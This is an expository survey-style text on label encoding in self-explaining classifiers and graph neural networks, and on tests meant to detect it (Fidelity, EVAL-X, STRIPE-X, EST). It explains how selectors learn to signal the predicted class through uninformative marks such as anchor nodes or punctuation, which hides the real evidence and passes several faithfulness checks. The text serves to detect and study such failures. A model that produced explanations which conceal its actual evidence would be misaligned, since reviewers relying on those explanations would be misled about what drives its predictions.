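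Letting the use decide is also risky, because the provider of an explanation often describes the use. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their choices and their justification. The credit rules go further by fixing part of the claim from outside, so a lender can't satisfy them just by choosing a convenient score.

A perfect Fidelity+ for an explanation that marks everything doesn't show whether the model uses its whole input or the explanation is mostly padding. Deleting smaller parts can help distinguish the two. If removing half of the elements never affects the probability, whatever else is missing, that half is padding. Testing elements one at a time isn't enough when the evidence is redundant. If many small deletions each lower the probability slightly, the evidence is probably spread across the input, and a rule or a count may explain the prediction better than any selection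 of elements.

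## Whether penalising size rewards explanations that hide the evidence

Size limits stop an explanation from marking the whole input, but they can also lead to explanations that hide the evidence a model uses. In a self-explaining model, a selector processes the whole input and marks some of its elements, and a classifier makes the prediction from those elements alone. If training rewards both accuracy and brevity, the selector can learn to predict the class itself and signal it to the classifier through which elements it marks. The resulting label-encoding explanation is small and indicates the predicted class, but does not show the evidence behind it.

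### Signals in text

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes this problem in text classifiers and calls it degeneration. In its simplest example, the selector marks the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. The classifier can then be perfectly accurate by checking only the mark's position, even if neither word is related to the class.

The paper also gives a real example from a beer review comparing the drink to swamp water. One model selected a full stop, "looks" and "no" (twice), but left out "pretty gross". Its selector received the predicted label as an extra input, which makes signalling easier.

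The paper sets three conditions for a good explanation. The marked words must predict the label as well as the full text does, and there must be few of them, in few separate stretches. Without the size condition, the full text would be a trivial solution. The third condition, comprehensiveness, rules out signalling:

H(Y | unmarked words) ≥ H(Y | marked words) + h

H is again entropy, here the uncertainty about the label Y, and h is a fixed margin. If the selector marks only a full stop, all the evidence remains in the unmarked words, which predict the label too well. To enforce the condition, the paper adds a second classifier that learns to predict the label from the unmarked words, and trains the selector to make that classifier fail.

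Comprehensiveness resembles Fidelity+, but it uses a separately trained classifier to evaluate the text left after the explanation is removed. The full text passes because removing it leaves nothing. The size limit therefore has to exclude the full text while leaving room for the evidence. If the evidence is longer than the limit, no honest explanation can meet all three conditions.

### Why one element can be the best solution

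Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a size penalty can make signalling the best strategy. They study methods that train a selector and a classifier together, rewarding accurate predictions and applying a penalty that grows with the number of marked features. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution marks at most one feature (Lemma 1).

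The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The selector identifies the class and marks its assigned feature, and the classifier infers the class from which feature is marked. Accuracy is already perfect, so showing two pieces of real evidence would increase the penalty without improving accuracy. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with L2X, a method they limited to one pixel per image of a handwritten digit. Its classifier was 96% accurate, although a single pixel can't show which digit someone wrote.

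*Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that leaving a feature out can also be a signal. Suppose a diagnosis depends on a blood test only through whether the result is normal, and 70% of patients have normal results. The selector can omit the test for these patients, and the classifier can learn that a missing result means a normal one. The explanation would then hide a relevant feature for 70% of patients, and the training loss would be lower than with the intended solution. The paper notes that it proves only the existence of such a solution, which training may never find.

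These results apply when the selector and the classifier are trained together. GNNExplainer and Zorro explain models whose weights are fixed, so the model can't learn a code while they search for an explanation. A size limit can still make these methods omit evidence, but label encoding is mainly a risk for self-explaining models.

### Separating the signal from the evidence

An explanation carries information through the values of the marked elements and through the selector's decision to mark those elements instead of others. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call an explanation encoding if the decision adds information about the label y that the values lack:

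P(y | marked values, selection) ≠ P(y | marked values)

In one hypothetical example, a method marks a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither value is evidence of the illness, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis. A method that always marks the same elements can't encode the diagnosis this way, because a choice that never varies carries no information. A method that always marks the whole input therefore hides nothing, even though it doesn't single anything out.

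Puli and colleagues also give an example with three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label matches a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it matches b with 90% probability. An explanation that marks only a when c is 1, and only b when c is 0, hides the role of c in determining which coin matters. Jethani and colleagues describe a medical equivalent. A blood test for heart injury can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is informative, so an explanation that marks only the scan hides the role of the blood test.

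ROAR, which retrains a model after deletion, gives this encoding explanation a perfect score because deleting the marked coin leaves nothing that predicts the label. EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to detect encoding, does better. It trains a separate classifier on inputs with randomly chosen features hidden, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the label. An explanation's score is the average log-probability that this classifier assigns to the true label from the marked values alone. The table shows the scores an ideal EVAL-X classifier would give in the coin example, using natural logarithms.

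| Coins marked | Encoding? | EVAL-X score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always c | No | −0.693 |
| Always a | No | −0.611 |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | Yes | −0.441 |
| c, plus a or b as above | No | −0.325 |
| All three | No | −0.325 |

Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible EVAL-X score always belongs to a non-encoding explanation. But if explanations may mark only one coin, none can reach that score, and the encoding explanation ranks highest. In this example, that happens only because the size limit is too tight. Allowing two coins solves the problem, since marking c and the coin it points to scores as well as marking everything.

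Their own score, STRIPE-X, ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. The whole input therefore beats the encoding explanation, and so does an explanation that always marks c, which predicts nothing on its own. So a score can reliably detect hidden evidence and still reward the whole input.

EVAL-X can also miss encoding in practice. In the sentence "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", marking "terrible" signals a negative review, although the word describes the day. Hsia and colleagues built explanations similarly, choosing the words most strongly associated with the predicted label. On film reviews, ten such words gave the EVAL-X classifier 83.7% accuracy, high enough to avoid being flagged as encoding.

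### Red, blue, green and violet nodes

Azzolin and colleagues give the clearest account for graphs in their 2026 paper reporting GSAT's whole-graph explanations. They define an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. Because these nodes are always present, they can't reveal a graph's class.

Their artificial dataset, RBGV, has an anchor set of two nodes. Each graph contains randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node with no connections. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones and negative otherwise. A self-explaining GNN can then work as follows:

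- The selector compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. It marks the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node if there aren't.
- The classifier predicts "positive" if it receives the violet node and "negative" if it receives the green one.

The model is always right, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. A second model could swap the roles of green and violet and be just as accurate, so the same node could "explain" opposite classes.

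Theorem 1 generalises the example. Five self-explaining designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can reach their lowest possible loss with explanations that mark a single anchor node, provided that the input determines the label, the selector marks each node fully in or out, and an anchor set exists. The proof also assumes that an explanation has to mark at least one node.

SMGNN's loss penalises size by adding λ/|V| for each marked node, where λ is a setting and |V| is the number of nodes in the graph. Suppose a graph has 30 blue nodes, 20 red ones and the two anchor nodes. An explanation that guarantees a blue majority, whatever happens to the other nodes, needs 21 blue nodes and adds 21λ/52 to the loss. Marking only the violet anchor node adds λ/52. Both explanations allow perfect predictions, so the loss is lower for the violet node.

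CAL has no size penalty, and its loss is the same for both explanations. Removing the penalty therefore removes the advantage of signalling, but doesn't reward the model for showing its evidence.

### A benchmark of explanations known to be wrong

Researchers usually can't check whether a faithfulness score catches bad explanations, because they don't know which explanations are bad. Azzolin and colleagues solved this by deliberately training models to be accurate while marking elements that say little or nothing about the class. They used three designs (SMGNN, GSAT and DIR) and four datasets:

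- In RBGV, the models marked the green or violet node.
- In MNISTsp, which turns images of digits into graphs, they marked background pixels.
- In MUTAG, they marked hydrogen or carbon atoms.
- In SST2P, the sentiment dataset, they marked the added comma or full stop.

The models learned to do this in 11 of the 12 combinations, and accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. DIR's accuracy on MNISTsp rose from 42% to 95%. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that signalling can make a task easier to learn.

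Azzolin and colleagues then counted how many of these explanations each test rejected. Tests of sufficiency reject an explanation if changing the unmarked part changes the predicted class or leaves the model very uncertain. Fidelity+ rejects an explanation if deleting it has neither effect. Tests that make random changes had 50 attempts per graph. The table gives the percentages rejected, averaged over five training runs. An ideal test would reject 100%.

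| Dataset | Model | Fidelity- | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity- | Swapping | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | SMGNN | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| RBGV | GSAT | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| RBGV | DIR | 32 | 27 | 8 | 3 | 48 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 88 | 58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MNISTsp | DIR | 93 | 55 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 59 | 5 | 72 | 99 | 96 |
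| MUTAG | GSAT | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| MUTAG | DIR | 70 | 4 | 75 | 99 | 97 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 8 | 44 | 4 | 14 | 54 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |
| SST2P | DIR | 50 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 49 |

Fidelity+ rejected only 4% to 5% of the explanations on MUTAG. Its average score there, the total variation distance between predictions, was 69 to 79 on a scale of 0 to 100. Deleting a signal changes the prediction because the classifier depends on it. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity tests in general can't expose label encoding. The size of the explanations may also have raised the scores on MUTAG, since deleting every carbon atom removes much of a typical molecule.

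Other failures in the table follow from what each test changes. Robust Fidelity- deletes only edges, but the class in RBGV depends on the number of nodes. The swapping test replaces the unmarked part of a graph with that of another graph from the same class. In RBGV, the replacement has the same majority colour, so the prediction stays the same.

### Why passing both fidelity tests isn't enough

A common response is to require an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary, as the characterization score does. Azzolin and colleagues show that the green node can meet both requirements.

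Suppose the explanation for a negative RBGV graph is the green node. If a researcher keeps only that node, no red or blue nodes are left. The model treats a tie as negative, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes Fidelity-. If the researcher deletes only the green node, the selector has nothing to signal with and the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the explanation also passes Fidelity+.

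The violet node doesn't pass both tests, because on its own it leaves the same tie between red and blue, which no longer supports a positive prediction. The combined test therefore detects the signal for only one of the two classes, because of how the model happens to treat an almost empty graph.

### Looking for the worst case

Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) considers every subgraph that contains the explanation. If S is the explanation, X the whole graph, f the model's output and d a measure of distance between outputs, then:

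EST(S) = max d(f(X), f(X′)), over all X′ with S ⊆ X′ ⊆ X

A lower value is better. EST takes the largest change instead of an average, so many harmless deletions can't hide one that changes the prediction. The green node now fails because some subgraphs keep it along with most of the blue nodes and few of the red ones.

In the benchmark, EST rejected between 48% and 100% of the known-unfaithful explanations, even where another test rejected almost none. In eight of the 12 combinations, it had the highest rejection rate of the tests in the table. In the other four, it trailed the best test by at most five points. The best test was the swapping test on MUTAG and Fidelity- for DIR on SST2P.

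The main drawback is the amount of computation. An RBGV graph with 52 nodes and one marked node has 2^51 (about two quadrillion) node selections that contain the explanation, before counting any choice of edges. Azzolin and colleagues therefore tried 50 random subgraphs per explanation, in which each unmarked node had a 50% chance of staying.

Random sampling finds a subgraph with a blue majority much more easily when a negative graph's red and blue counts are close. If the graph has 30 red nodes and 20 blue ones, a random subgraph has a blue majority about 6% of the time, so 50 attempts have about a 95% chance of finding one. With 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, the chance for 50 attempts is well below one in a thousand. This probably explains why EST missed about half of the explanations on RBGV. More attempts raised its rejection rate for GSAT from 49% to about 65%.

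EST could also reject a good explanation because of distribution shift. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider approving a misleading explanation worse than rejecting a faithful one. They checked for false alarms by training models to mark all the relevant evidence, such as every node of the majority colour or the whole digit and its surroundings. EST rejected only 1% to 7% of these explanations, while the swapping test rejected 35% to 93%. The swapping test's near-perfect rates on MNISTsp in the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones.

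This check was possible only on RBGV and MNISTsp, where the evidence was known. On MUTAG, where EST's rejection rate exceeded 90%, some rejections could therefore be due to distribution shift rather than the hidden evidence.

Azzolin and colleagues also tested explanations that look right to people. They added patches to MNISTsp whose colour revealed the digit, and trained models to mark only the digit itself. The models were almost 100% accurate, but accuracy fell below 4% when the researchers swapped the colours and to about 9% when they blacked out the digit. The models therefore relied on both, but the explanations included only the digit. EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's, while Robust Fidelity- rejected 0% and 16%.

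### What ordinary training produces

Deliberately manipulated models show that such explanations are possible, but not that they arise by accident. Azzolin and colleagues therefore also trained models in the usual way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. The table gives average accuracy and rejection rates, and what the explanations typically marked in one of the runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Typical marks | Rejected by Fidelity- | Rejected by EST |
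|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | DIR, limited to 1% of nodes | 98% | Violet node for one class, a blue node for the other | 28% | 70% |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 99% | Green and violet nodes for one class, nothing for the other | 54% | 87% |
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | One red node or one blue node | 12% | 59% |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 87% | Background pixels | 69% | 99.5% |
| SST2P | DIR, limited to 10% of nodes | 83% | Comma and full stop for one class, often stop words for the other | 38% | 50% |

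Nobody deliberately trained these models to use anchor nodes or punctuation. Theorem 1 doesn't even cover DIR, because DIR marks a fixed share of nodes instead of being penalised for each one. Azzolin and colleagues say DIR has a safeguard similar to the second classifier in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, but the safeguard evidently wasn't enough.

The 1% limit was deliberately extreme. An RBGV graph has about 100 nodes at most, so DIR could mark roughly one node. One node can't show whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, so the model could be accurate only by signalling. With a 50% limit, the model was 99.8% accurate, and the 1% limit lowered that by less than two percentage points. A researcher looking only at accuracy would have had little reason to think the 1% limit was too tight.

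GSAT's explanations on RBGV are harder to judge. A single blue node points towards the right answer but hides that the model has to compare all the nodes. Azzolin and colleagues count this as a failure to disclose evidence, and EST rejected most of these explanations.

Not all explanations encoded the label. When its settings didn't force explanations to be very small, GSAT marked the digits in MNISTsp, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. SMGNN also marked emotional words in SST2P, as described earlier. Small explanations can therefore be informative, but the training loss alone doesn't guarantee that they will be.

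### Redundant explanations still pass

The whole input gets a perfect EST score, as GSAT's whole-graph explanations did. Adding elements to an explanation can never worsen its exact EST score, because a larger explanation leaves fewer subgraphs to test. EST can therefore detect when an explanation leaves out evidence, but not when it includes unnecessary elements.

Padding an explanation also causes problems. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examines why self-explaining GNNs give different explanations when retrained from different random starting points. It traces both the inconsistency and the associated inaccuracy to redundancy, which arises when training constrains explanation size too weakly. A follow-up, *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, finds that explanations disagree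 mostly on unimportant features, while the important ones stay stable.

Tai and colleagues find that redundancy is hard to eliminate, but that combining several models can reduce its harm. This fits the follow-up's result, because averaging keeps the marks that the models agree on and weakens the rest. Averaging might also blur signals, since separately trained models may use different codes. But if the evidence were hidden in every model's explanation, combining the explanations wouldn't recover it.

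Given what happened to DIR, Tai and colleagues can't remedy weak size constraints simply by strengthening them. It would be safer to require an explanation to pass EST first, and then prefer the smallest. If EST could check every subgraph, the smallest explanation that passed would be a minimal sufficient subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that EST accepts these subgraphs, but leave open whether they can sometimes be misleading.

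In the RBGV graph with 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones, the smallest passing explanation of the signalling model has 22 nodes. These are the violet node, which the classifier needs, and 21 blue nodes, which guarantee that the selector marks the violet node. A size limit of ten nodes would exclude this explanation.
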